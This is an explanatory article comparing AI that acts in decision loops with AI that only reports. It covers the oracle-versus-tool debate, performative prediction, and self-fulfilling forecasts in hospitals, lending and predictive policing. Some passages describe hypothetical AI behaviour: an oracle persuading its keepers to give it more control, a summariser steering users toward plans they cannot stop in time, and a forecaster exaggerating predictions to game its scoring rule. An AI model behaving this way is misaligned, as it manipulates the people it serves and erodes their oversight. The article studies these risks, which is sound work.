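# Risks of AI that acts in decision loops compared with AI that only reports

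## Reporting, recommending and acting

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems at different points in a decision. A weather model predicts that rain is likely, and a farmer decides what to do. A trading program buys and sells shares without anyone approving the orders. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI might cause harm and how to prevent it, have long debated whether systems that only inform people are safer than systems that act, and by how much.

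People who make that argument tend to confuse the question of who carries out the act with the question of whether the system's output affects the thing it is assessing. Software with no access to any machinery can still change a great deal, because people read its output and act on it.

### One bed, two patients

A decision loop is a repeated cycle of observing, assessing, choosing, acting and observing the result. A thermostat completes the cycle every few minutes, while a government takes years. AI can enter the loop at several points, and a hypothetical case shows how much difference the point of entry makes.

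A hospital has one free intensive-care bed. A woman in the emergency department has sepsis, and a man on a surgical ward is having more and more trouble breathing. If the hospital's software only reports, it displays a 30% chance of dying within two days for the woman and 20% for the man. A report is an output that states what is or will be the case and leaves the choice to someone else. The bed stays empty until the doctor on duty works out what it would do for each patient, chooses between them and writes the transfer order.

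The software could instead offer conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone takes a given action. The bed would cut the woman's risk from 30% to 25% and the man's from 20% to 5%, so the sicker patient would gain less. The doctor no longer has to estimate the effect of the bed, but must still weigh the two cases and give the order. The designers have also shaped the choice a little by picking the options on the screen, which may not include a transfer to the hospital across town.

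A recommendation goes further than a report by naming the option to take, here "give the bed to the man". The software now weighs the options, and it does so using a value judgement that the doctor may not notice, namely that the bed should go wherever it prevents the most expected deaths. Nothing happens until the doctor approves.

Suppose the software now places the transfer order itself, and the order goes through at 2:15 unless the doctor cancels it. A doctor who agrees has nothing left to do, but one who disagrees has to notice the order in time to cancel it. If the doctor is asleep, the man gets the bed, which would previously have stayed empty. The software has become an acting system, meaning an AI system whose output takes effect without a person first approving it. This is true even though the doctor can cancel the order, because not cancelling it doesn't count as approval.

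The hospital could drop the veto and have a consultant read the log at eight o'clock. The transfer would then happen without anyone having to act. The consultant could give the bed to somebody else but could not restore the six hours of intensive care the woman had lost, so this kind of review helps only to the extent that the action can be reversed. The hospital could also drop the review. It would then discover a bad rule for allocating beds only if someone happened to study the death rates.

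A porter pushes the patient down the corridor in every version, but what matters is who approved the move. In the later versions no one did, including the porter, so those versions are not advisory. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery company that sets routes and bonuses while its drivers do the driving. Organisations mostly act through people in this way, and software can too.

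### Who acts, and what the output changes

If the plain report instead puts the woman's risk at 95%, the doctor may conclude that the bed would be wasted on her and give it to the man. If she then dies, the forecast may have been right, or it may have been badly wrong and come true because the doctor believed it. The software may therefore have caused her death even though it had no power to act.

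So the two questions need separate answers:

| | The output does not affect what it assesses | The output affects what it assesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A person decides what to do** | An eclipse forecast | A published forecast of a bank run |
| **The output takes effect without approval** | An irrigation controller acting on a rain forecast | A trading system acting on a price that its own trades move |

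A forecast is performative if announcing it changes the probability of the event it predicts. Forecasting a bank run can make one more likely. A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash, so a depositor who reads that a run is coming has a good reason to withdraw before everybody else does, and if enough depositors do this, there is a run. An eclipse forecast is not performative, because announcing it has no effect on where the Moon's shadow falls. Performative forecasts have their own mathematical theory.

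The irrigation controller opens valves without human approval. When the rain forecast is wrong, the farmer loses water or part of a crop, but the valves don't affect whether it rains. A trading system that sells because a price is falling pushes the price down further, so its next reading of the market seems to confirm that selling was correct. Chin and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when ordinary trading algorithms without AI fell into a rapid feedback loop and briefly crashed the stock market.

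A system in the top row can be more dangerous than one in the bottom row. The bank-run forecast only informs people but can bring down a bank, while the irrigation controller acts all day and at worst ruins a field.

The columns also differ in how easily anyone can catch a mistake. If the controller's forecast was for rain and the morning is dry, the forecast was wrong. But a bank run that follows a published forecast of one makes the forecast look correct, even if the bank would have been fine had nobody published it, so the outcome is no longer a clean test of the forecast.

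Whether a forecast can affect what it predicts depends on what it is about. Publishing an eclipse forecast cannot change the Moon's path, but it does affect hotel prices along the path of the shadow, so anyone forecasting those prices has to take the publication into account.

### Oracles and tools

The AI safety literature started from the top row, but with machines far more capable than hospital software. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the debate, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "oracle AI" for a superintelligent system (one that far exceeds human ability) that only answers questions. The idea was in circulation by December 2005. That month, in *Re: Passive AI*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Bostrom suggested that a wise user could ask an oracle questions that would make later steps safer, but granted that an unwise user might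 ask dangerous ones.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the idea in detail in *Thinking inside the box*. Their oracle acts in the world only by answering questions, and they concluded that even this narrow design "presents considerable challenges". Answers still affect the world, and a capable enough system with goals of its own could use them to persuade its keepers to give it more control.

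In the same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group working on the dangers of superintelligent AI, for neglecting AI designed as a "tool" rather than an "agent". *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum repost of the relevant passage, uses Google Maps as its example of a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user is free to ignore. Karnofsky wrote out the contrast as two short programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a fixed data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas the agent executes A. Karnofsky argued that a programmer who can separate the calculation from what follows it can simply choose the tool.

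Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an oracle. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was a system with goals, which people would either confine or carefully design to want to be helpful. A tool has no goals, so it has no reason to trick anybody. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, whose title makes the rival claim that tools tend to become agents, traces the term "tool mode" to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn.

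Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had already argued, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes, that even a machine for answering questions needs goals "in order to decide how to think", because good answers are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague, given that much existing software searches hard for an answer and then only displays it. In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky instead criticised the step of summarising a plan for the user. He argued that a program has to model the user and choose among possible explanations by some criterion, and that nobody had written down a criterion that was safe to optimise.

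*Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) argues that if the program favours summaries that people will later agree were good, a plan that rewires people's minds until they agree will score very well, however cheerful its label. Armstrong also pointed out that a plan which needs human cooperation fails if the humans get suspicious and stop halfway through, so a search for effective plans will favour those that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. One commenter objected that Karnofsky had in mind something more transparent and much less powerful than the machine Armstrong was attacking. This seems fair, and it means that Armstrong and Karnofsky were partly arguing about different machines.

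Much of the dispute depends on a detail that Karnofsky's short programs leave open, as another commenter on the repost pointed out. The programs don't specify whether an action's score predicts what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the program displays it. If the program scores only the results of carrying out the action, it gives no weight to how the display affects the reader, and it stays close to Google Maps. If it scores the results of displaying the action, it chooses its words for their effects, and calling it a tool doesn't make anyone safer. The table's two columns differ in the same way, and here the difference lies in a single line of code.

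Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared these designs. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists four "castes": oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign pursues broad aims in the world without waiting for commands. Bostrom also considered a genie that previews the result of a command and asks for confirmation, much as the hospital software recommends a transfer and waits. The castes mostly sort systems by row, but they don't specify whether an oracle's answers change the things they describe.

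### Taking over one part of the loop

A caste describes a whole system, whereas Chin and colleagues divide the decision loop into three functions: sensing, decision-making and intervention. Sensing includes measuring what the last intervention did, and decision-making covers both assessing and choosing. AI can take over any of these functions while people keep the others. Chin and colleagues ask whether people keep control, which they define as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This is different from asking whether people can command the AI.

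In live facial recognition, software takes over sensing by flagging matches, and police officers decide whether to make an arrest. Chin and colleagues note that wrongful arrests have been documented and that some authorities have stopped using the technology because of its errors. Only the officers had the power to make these arrests, but they acted wrongly because they relied on a bad report. Social media recommendation algorithms similarly filter what voters see before they start deciding.

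The examples of decision-making include credit approval and COMPAS, a statistical model that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend and that falsely labelled black defendants as high-risk. COMPAS is an awkward fit because a risk score is a report, and a judge still rules. It counts as decision-making only to the extent that judges follow the score, and finding that out requires studying judges.

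Software can take over intervention alone, as it does in factory robots that make what people have already decided to build. Another example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz facility. It is not known to have involved AI, but it shows that software can affect physical machinery with no one at the controls. Self-driving cars take over all three functions, as do weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human involvement.

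Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, even when the systems involved are far short of superintelligence. If the hospital's risk scores slowly become inaccurate, the hospital loses control of its beds even though a doctor still signs every order. The definition is very broad, though. Chin and colleagues accept that a broken thermostat also counts as a loss of control, so the term alone is little guide to how much anyone should worry.

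### Agency by degrees

*Reckoning with AI Agents*, a report by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert on a 2025 symposium in Oxford, describes agency as a spectrum, whereas Karnofsky's contrast makes it sound like a yes-or-no property. A thermostat senses and reacts. A robot vacuum cleaner needs some model of the room, and a self-driving car has to see, plan and cope with new situations. The report borrows four dimensions from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: how independently a system acts, how large its effects are, how complex its goals are, and how wide a range of tasks it can do.

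*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses three dimensions to design a system that scores low on two of them. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

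Goal-directedness is the hardest of the three to define, and their example of a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) helps. If its developers train it simply to give accurate probabilities for what it observes, it has no preference in this sense, but it does if they arbitrarily make one category count double. Similarly, a language model trained only to match the statistics of human text has no goals as a predictor, but further training or the software built around it can easily supply some.

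An earlier statement of the framework, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), claims that an AI system needs all three properties to pose these dangers. Fornasiere and colleagues start from a weaker claim, which is easier to defend, that removing any one property substantially reduces the risk. They also say that an intelligent, goal-directed system with no affordances cannot affect the world. This is true but of limited use, since nobody would build a system that could not even display an answer. Their own example of the scale counts displaying something as an affordance. How much effect a displayed answer has depends on who reads it and what they do next.

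A system's degree of agency is therefore separate from whether it needs approval to act. A thermostat acts without approval but has hardly any agency, while a highly intelligent model with strong preferences might only answer questions. The hospital could go from recommendations to unreviewed action in an afternoon by connecting the software's output to the system that assigns beds. This would widen the software's affordances without changing the model or any preferences it acquired in training.

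## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a newspaper prints its software's estimate that the risk of a run on a local bank is 20%. Some readers withdraw their savings as a precaution, which raises the risk to 35% and makes the printed number wrong. Printing 35% instead may not help, because a higher number may frighten more people. Could the newspaper print any number that would still be right after people read it?

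How a forecast affects the event it predicts depends on the reaction function, a rule f that takes the announced forecast p and gives the true probability f(p) of the event after the announcement. For an eclipse, f is flat because the forecast has no effect on the event. For a bank run, f rises with p, which tends to make forecasts self-fulfilling. A falling f tends to make forecasts self-negating, as often happens with traffic jams, since drivers who expect a jam on one road take another.

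Announcing a forecast p can change the probability of the event to f(p). A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after it is announced, so that f(p) = p. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty. If a forecaster announces 20% while believing that the announcement will make the risk 35%, readers can't rely on the number. Honesty in this sense concerns only whether the number is right, so an honest forecast can still cause a bank to fail.

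### Can a public forecast be right?

In the 1920s, many of the economist Oskar Morgenstern's colleagues hoped to chart the course of the economy with new statistical methods. Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself, and that the same held for forecasts about society in general (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that came true because Oedipus's parents tried to escape it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) lists the Oedipus effect and Morgenstern's argument among the claims that correct public prediction is impossible.

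In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed for prices, and Herbert Simon showed for elections, that a correct public forecast can exist even when the forecast influences the outcome. Morgenstern was right that a forecaster who ignores this influence will tend to miss. Simon considered voters who join the candidate leading in the polls and voters who rally to the one trailing. Either group can make a pollster's forecast wrong if the pollster forgets about them, but a pollster who allows for them can still find a number that comes true.

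The proof assumes only that f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announced forecast never makes the resulting probability jump. The graph of f fits in a square, with the announced forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting probability running from 0 to 1 up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal. The graph starts on the left edge, where it can't be below the diagonal because no probability is below 0, and ends on the right edge, where it can't be above the diagonal because no probability exceeds 1. Because f is continuous, its graph must touch the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point. For forecasts over more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

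A continuous f can have more than one fixed point. If the slope of f stays below 1, there is only one, because raising the announcement always raises the true probability by a smaller amount. With fixed points at both 20% and 60%, raising the announcement by 40 points would raise the true probability by exactly 40.

If the slope also stays safely above −1, a forecaster can find the fixed point by announcing a number, then announcing the probability that results, and repeating. This works because the gap between the announced number and the resulting probability shrinks each time. If drivers overreact, the method fails even though the fixed point is unique. A forecast of a jam keeps drivers off the road, the next forecast of an empty road brings them back, and the forecasts keep alternating.

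According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some authors think the 1954 results rarely apply because real societies rarely react as smoothly as the continuity assumption requires. Their objection has merit for institutions with cut-offs. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60%, and a certain kind of student graduates 75% of the time with help and 55% without it. Any forecast below 60% triggers help and turns out too low, and any forecast of 60% or more prevents help and turns out too high, so no fixed point exists. Thousands of depositors, however, react fairly smoothly as a group because they have different breaking points.

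Perdomo shows that even the school's forecaster can make forecasts that match outcomes on average, if it can randomise. It could announce 60% for a random three-quarters of the students and slightly under 60% for the rest. On average, 60% of them would graduate, as forecast. An auditor who sorted the students by the exact number announced would still find a mismatch, because those just under 60% graduate far more often than those at 60%. Perdomo's guarantee for cases like this covers only checks that treat almost identical forecasts almost identically.

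Perdomo's result also fills a gap in the 1954 papers, which proved that a correct forecast exists but gave no efficient way to find it. In practice, the forecaster doesn't know f. Perdomo's method makes forecasts one at a time, keeps a running tally of how far they have missed, and picks each new forecast so that the tally grows slowly whatever happens. At the end, it picks at random from the rules it has used. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, roughly as fast as if the forecasts had no influence on the outcome.

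### One bank, three honest forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues give the newspaper's bank a reaction function that is continuous but has several fixed points:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The formula is made up for illustration, and nobody has measured one for a real bank. The forecast is a fixed point when the product on the right is zero, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The true probability is lower than the announced one between 0.1 and 0.6, where the product is positive, and higher between 0.6 and 0.9, where the product is negative.

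Suppose the newspaper announces 0.5. The true probability is then 0.476, so the newspaper corrects its forecast to 0.476, which calms readers a little more and lowers the probability again. Starting at 0.7 sends the corrections the other way:

| Number of corrections | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |

Corrections that start from 0.5 end at 0.1, where the bank probably survives, while those that start from 0.7 end at 0.9, where it probably fails. The newspaper does what a conscientious forecaster should at every step, replacing a wrong number with the latest right one, but the outcome still depends on its first guess.

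A forecast of 0.6 is also accurate, but this fixed point is unstable. The slope of f there is about 1.2, so a forecast that misses 0.6 by one percentage point produces a probability that misses it by 1.2 points, and the gap grows each time the forecast is revised to match. At 0.1 and 0.9 the slopes are 0.4 and 0.64, so small errors shrink with each revision.

An auditor who looked at a hundred such banks would find nothing wrong with any of the three forecasts. If the newspaper announced 0.1 for all of them, about ten would suffer runs, and if it announced 0.9, about ninety would. Either set of forecasts would match what happened, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the future in which most of the banks survive. Heitzig describes the same problem with a founder who asks an oracle about a startup's chances, where 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced. Whatever rule the oracle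 uses to pick one, it is deciding what the startup's chances will be, which the founder didn't ask it to do.

### Models that learn from their own effects

Unlike a newspaper that publishes one number about one bank, a machine-learning model makes separate forecasts for thousands of people, and its developers regularly retrain it on what happened to them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, worked out what happens when the forecasts affect the training data. Their main tool, the distribution map, serves the same purpose as the reaction function. It takes a model and gives the distribution of data that people will produce once the model is in use, including any changes in their behaviour.

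"Performative Prediction" defines two standards for a model whose forecasts change the data it is tested on. A model is performatively stable if no other model would make smaller errors on the data that the first model's use has produced. It is performatively optimal if no other model, used in its place, would make smaller errors on the data that resulted. Developers can check stability from their own records, but they can't check optimality from those records alone, because the records don't show what would have happened under a different model.

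Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their example is easily adapted to lending. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have poor credit records, and 70% of these would default at the ordinary interest rate. The lender charges them a higher rate as their forecast risk of default rises above 50%, and every five points above 50% add one point to the true risk. The other applicants have good records, and 30% of them would default at the ordinary rate. The lender charges them a lower rate as their forecast risk falls below 50%, and every five points below 50% take one point off the true risk.

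A model trained on the old records forecasts 70% for the risky group. Higher interest rates push their defaults to 74%. The lender retrains the model, which now forecasts 74%, and defaults rise to 74.8%. The forecast and the default rate eventually settle at 75%, which gives the stable model. The optimal model forecasts about 83%, although only about 77% of the risky group then default. Its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. The error is lower because the exaggerated forecast makes outcomes more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Whether a predictor would exploit its influence this way depends on how people train and score it.

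Retraining worked in this example because the borrowers reacted mildly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. β is how strongly a change in the data changes the slope of the error the model is trained to minimise, and γ is how sharply that error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the loans this factor is one fifth, so the forecast errors vanish quickly. Under slightly different conditions, they also show that every stable model is close to every optimal one when ε is small, so the difference between stable and optimal models hardly matters for forecasts with little influence.

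If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on real credit records from 18,357 people. The simulated applicants could adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer than they were. Retraining converged in a few rounds when these features were hard to change, but when they were easy to change, the lender and the applicants kept reacting to each other indefinitely. The researchers chose the rule by which applicants adjusted their features, so the simulation tests the theory more than it shows how real borrowers behave.

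*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes these conditions. It guarantees stability for learning methods with low regret, meaning methods whose total error over time is nearly as small as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The guarantee holds however people react to the forecasts. The paper also explains that earlier results needed strict conditions because, without them, a single stable model may not exist, or finding it may be at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, a problem with no known efficient general solution.

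Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey the field's first half-decade. They report that optimal models remain much harder to find than stable ones, because finding them usually means exploring how people would respond to many different models, and a lender can't easily try out a thousand credit policies on the public. They also point out that the basic theory assumes people react to a model as though it were the first ever used on them, which is doubtful for borrowers who have spent years learning what lenders want.

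In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) reviewed 84 works and sorted the feedback by what the decision changes. It may change the outcome, as when a higher interest rate causes a default. It may change a person's features, or determine which people appear in the data, as when a lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. They propose that organisations rate a model by how strongly its forecasts affect events and how much harm this could do, and then choose how much human or technical intervention it needs. This is sensible, but ordinary accuracy checks don't measure how strongly forecasts affect events.

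Stability alone doesn't make a forecast good, either. Perdomo (2025) constructs an event whose probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. An honest forecaster who hovers around 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecasts imply, and so has no evidence that anything is wrong. But this is the worst available equilibrium, because the forecasts are no better than a coin toss. A forecaster who always announced 0% would be wrong only one time in a hundred.

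### Accurate and harmful

An accurate forecast can still harm patients. Suppose that patients of a certain type survive 50% of the time with treatment and 10% of the time without it. In the past, doctors thought these patients were hopeless and didn't treat them, so a model trained on the old records forecasts a 10% chance of survival. The hospital treats only patients with at least a 30% forecast chance, so doctors continue not to treat this group. Ten of the next hundred such patients survive, which makes the forecast perfectly calibrated, but treatment would have saved forty more.

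If the model had forecast 50%, the doctors would have treated all hundred patients, fifty would have survived, and the forecast would also have been perfectly calibrated. Like the bank, the hospital has two possible forecasts that would each prove accurate but lead to different futures. Retraining on new records can't move the model from one forecast to the other, because every new death fits the 10%. The hospital would have to treat some patients despite the 10% forecast to find out that the forecast was causing deaths.

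The model in this example changed nothing, but it made an old mistake look statistically justified. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in a simple setting, if a model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated once doctors act on it, the doctors either treat patients as they did before or have changed treatment only where it has no effect. Perfect calibration before and after deployment therefore means that the model hasn't improved anybody's care, even though it sounds like the best possible result.

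A model can also make care worse and still appear to perform well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would help most.

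A hypothetical example shows why the usual checks can miss this. With treatment, 60 of 100 patients with slow tumours and 40 of 100 with fast tumours survive six months. If treatment is withdrawn from the patients with fast tumours, only 20 of them survive, so 20 more people die. Hospitals often judge a model by its discrimination, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Here discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because withdrawing treatment widens the survival gap between the two groups.

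A calibration check would catch the problem at this stage, since the model forecasts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% survive. But the standard response to a badly calibrated model is to retrain it. The retrained model would forecast 20% and the doctors would go on withholding treatment, so the forecast would be right and the only warning sign of the harm would be gone.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations, which produced harmful models of this kind with treatment effects of ordinary size. They found that the meaning of a change in discrimination depends on the hospital's earlier policy. If a hospital now treats only the patients with the best predicted outcomes, a rise in discrimination is a sign of harm if it used to treat everyone and a sign of benefit if it used to treat no one. These results assume a single yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy that treated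 all patients alike, so hospitals should not use them as a checklist. But they are enough to refute the general claim that a model which keeps predicting well must be doing no harm.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can follow up with them after discharge. If the follow-up works, the patients stay at home and the forecasts turn out wrong. A hospital that judged such a model by its accuracy might switch it off even though it was helping patients.

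Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from American and European medical regulators focused on monitoring predictive performance. They prefer a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares how the two groups' patients fare. Such a trial directly measures the model's effect on patients, which is what people care about, whether or not its forecasts come true.

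### Life support after cardiac arrest

Intensive-care doctors have long faced this problem, even without AI. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, so the doctors and the family agree to withdraw life support, and Hans dies. The decision may well have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out.

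*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* gives an idea of how often this might happen. It covered 2,391 people who were resuscitated but remained comatose, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. A panel of 38 international experts reviewed these deaths and believed that 913 of the patients (63.8%) would have had some chance of recovery if treatment had continued. This doesn't mean that 913 people would have recovered, because the chance may have been small and nobody can check the experts' opinions against outcomes any more than the original prognoses. Even so, many deaths in the medical records aren't good evidence of what treatment could have achieved.

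A model trained on such records would learn that patients like Hans die. If doctors then withdrew life support because of its forecasts, the resulting deaths would make the same conclusion seem better supported when the next version was trained. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* warns of this loop and suggests giving less weight to deaths that followed a decision to stop treatment, and learning from patients whose treatment continued despite a poor forecast. Both ideas would help, but discounting the affected deaths leaves less data, and patients whose families insisted on continuing may differ from the rest in ways that the records don't show.

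### Patrols and arrest records

In policing, a forecast can distort the evidence even if it has no effect on crime. Some police forces use software that predicts where crime will occur and send officers there. The officers record the crimes they discover, and those records go into the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this loop with a simple mathematical model, an urn of coloured balls.

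The city has one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each day the software draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour. The number of red balls can therefore grow only on days when the officer is in A.

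Even if the two districts have identical crime rates, the urn almost never ends up half red and half black. The long-run share of red balls is random, and its probability distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it started with one of each, every split is equally likely. Running the software for longer does not correct its estimate of how crime is divided between the districts.

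Suppose an officer discovers a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B. A sensible allocation would send slightly more patrols to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn instead fills with black balls until virtually every patrol goes to B. The small difference in discovery rates adds an extra black ball slightly more often, which sends more patrols to B, and those patrols lead to more black balls.

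They then filled the urn using past police records from Oakland, California, and took public-health estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. For the two districts with the most recorded incidents, the correct split was 56.7% of patrols to one and 43.3% to the other. Over a thousand simulated days, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to the first. Adding crimes that residents report, which don't depend on where the officers are, reduced the error but didn't remove it. The researchers also ran year-long simulations of PredPol, a commercial system in use in Los Angeles and elsewhere. Its allocations varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the correct split.

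In this model, patrols have no effect on crime. The same number of people in A use drugs whether or not an officer is there to see it. Patrols change only the record of crime, which is what the software is really forecasting. The forecast "nearly all of them in B" comes true for the incidents police log, but it is badly wrong about where crime happens, and the difference can't be detected from the data. The arithmetic is the same whether a sergeant follows the forecast or the software dispatches the patrol car itself.

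Ensign and colleagues propose discarding incidents in proportion to how often officers visit a district. If officers go to one district 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the police throw away 90% of the incidents they discover in the first and 10% of those they discover in the second. This offsets the extra incidents officers discover in a district only because they go there more often. With the correction, the urn converged to the right split, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around it. The police don't need access to the software's inner workings, because they only filter its input.

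But the remedy assumes that officers in a district discover crimes at a rate that matches the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting varies with area and type of crime. If officers stop more people in B than in A for the same behaviour, patrols in B will record more incidents on average, and even the corrected software will predict more crime there.

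## When a predictor gains by steering events

The lender's most accurate model exaggerated the risk of default because this made defaults easier to predict. Judging a forecaster only by its errors encourages the same behavior, even with scoring methods that statisticians designed to reward honesty.

### Rewarding an honest forecast

Suppose a newspaper pays a forecaster by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score earns more money. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If the event has a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

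More generally, if the event has probability q and the forecaster announces p, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the squared error of the forecast. The second is the variance of the event, which is greatest when q is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. If q doesn't depend on the announcement, the forecaster can reduce only the error, and announcing q removes it. When q is 70%, announcing 85% instead would raise the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.2325.

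A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the event. Examples include the Brier score and the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Developers use the log score when they train language models to predict text. Most work on these rules takes the condition that the forecast does not affect the event for granted. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956, assuming that neither the forecaster nor the person paying could influence the event.

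### An exaggeration that pays

Now suppose that readers react to the forecast, and the reaction function is

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7)

Every point added to the forecast adds 0.3 points to the true probability. The only fixed point is 70%, but announcing 70% doesn't earn the best score:

| Announced | Resulting probability | Squared error | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
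| 80% | 73% | 0.005 | 0.197 | 0.202 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 90% | 76% | 0.020 | 0.182 | 0.202 |
| 100% | 79% | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |

The forecaster scores best by reporting 85%, even though that is wrong by more than ten percentage points. It accepts some error in exchange for an event that is easier to predict. Reporting that the event is certain scores exactly as well as reporting the truth.

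Even a slight exaggeration improves the forecaster's expected Brier score, because the score squares the error. Announcing 71% adds almost no squared error and reduces the variance by about 25 times as much. If the fixed point were 30%, the forecaster would gain by announcing too low a number. The direction of the exaggeration also reverses when a forecast is self-negating. Suppose a traffic jam has a 70% chance when the forecast is 70%, and every point added to the forecast keeps enough drivers at home to cut the risk by 0.3 points. The forecaster then scores best by announcing about 66%, which brings a few more drivers onto the road and raises the risk to 71%.

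How much a predictor can gain from a dishonest report depends heavily on how strongly people react to it. If the slope in the table's example were 0.375 or more, the best report would be 100%. If the slope were 0.03, meaning that people hardly acted on the forecast, the best report would be 70.6%, and the gain over honesty would shrink from 0.009 to about 0.00004.

The newspaper's forecast of a bank run, with its fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, is a worse case. If the software picks whatever number has the best expected Brier score, it announces that a run is certain. This announcement makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for announcing 10%, which would also be an accurate forecast. The software scores better this way only because a bank that is almost sure to fail is easier to predict than one that will probably survive.

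### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

Oesterheld and colleagues looked for scoring rules that would keep a forecaster honest. They proved that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the report with the highest expected score is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. With two outcomes, an honest report is best only by coincidence. Either the forecast has no influence at exactly that point, or the fixed point is exactly where the rule gives an honest forecaster the lowest expected score, which is 50% for the Brier score.

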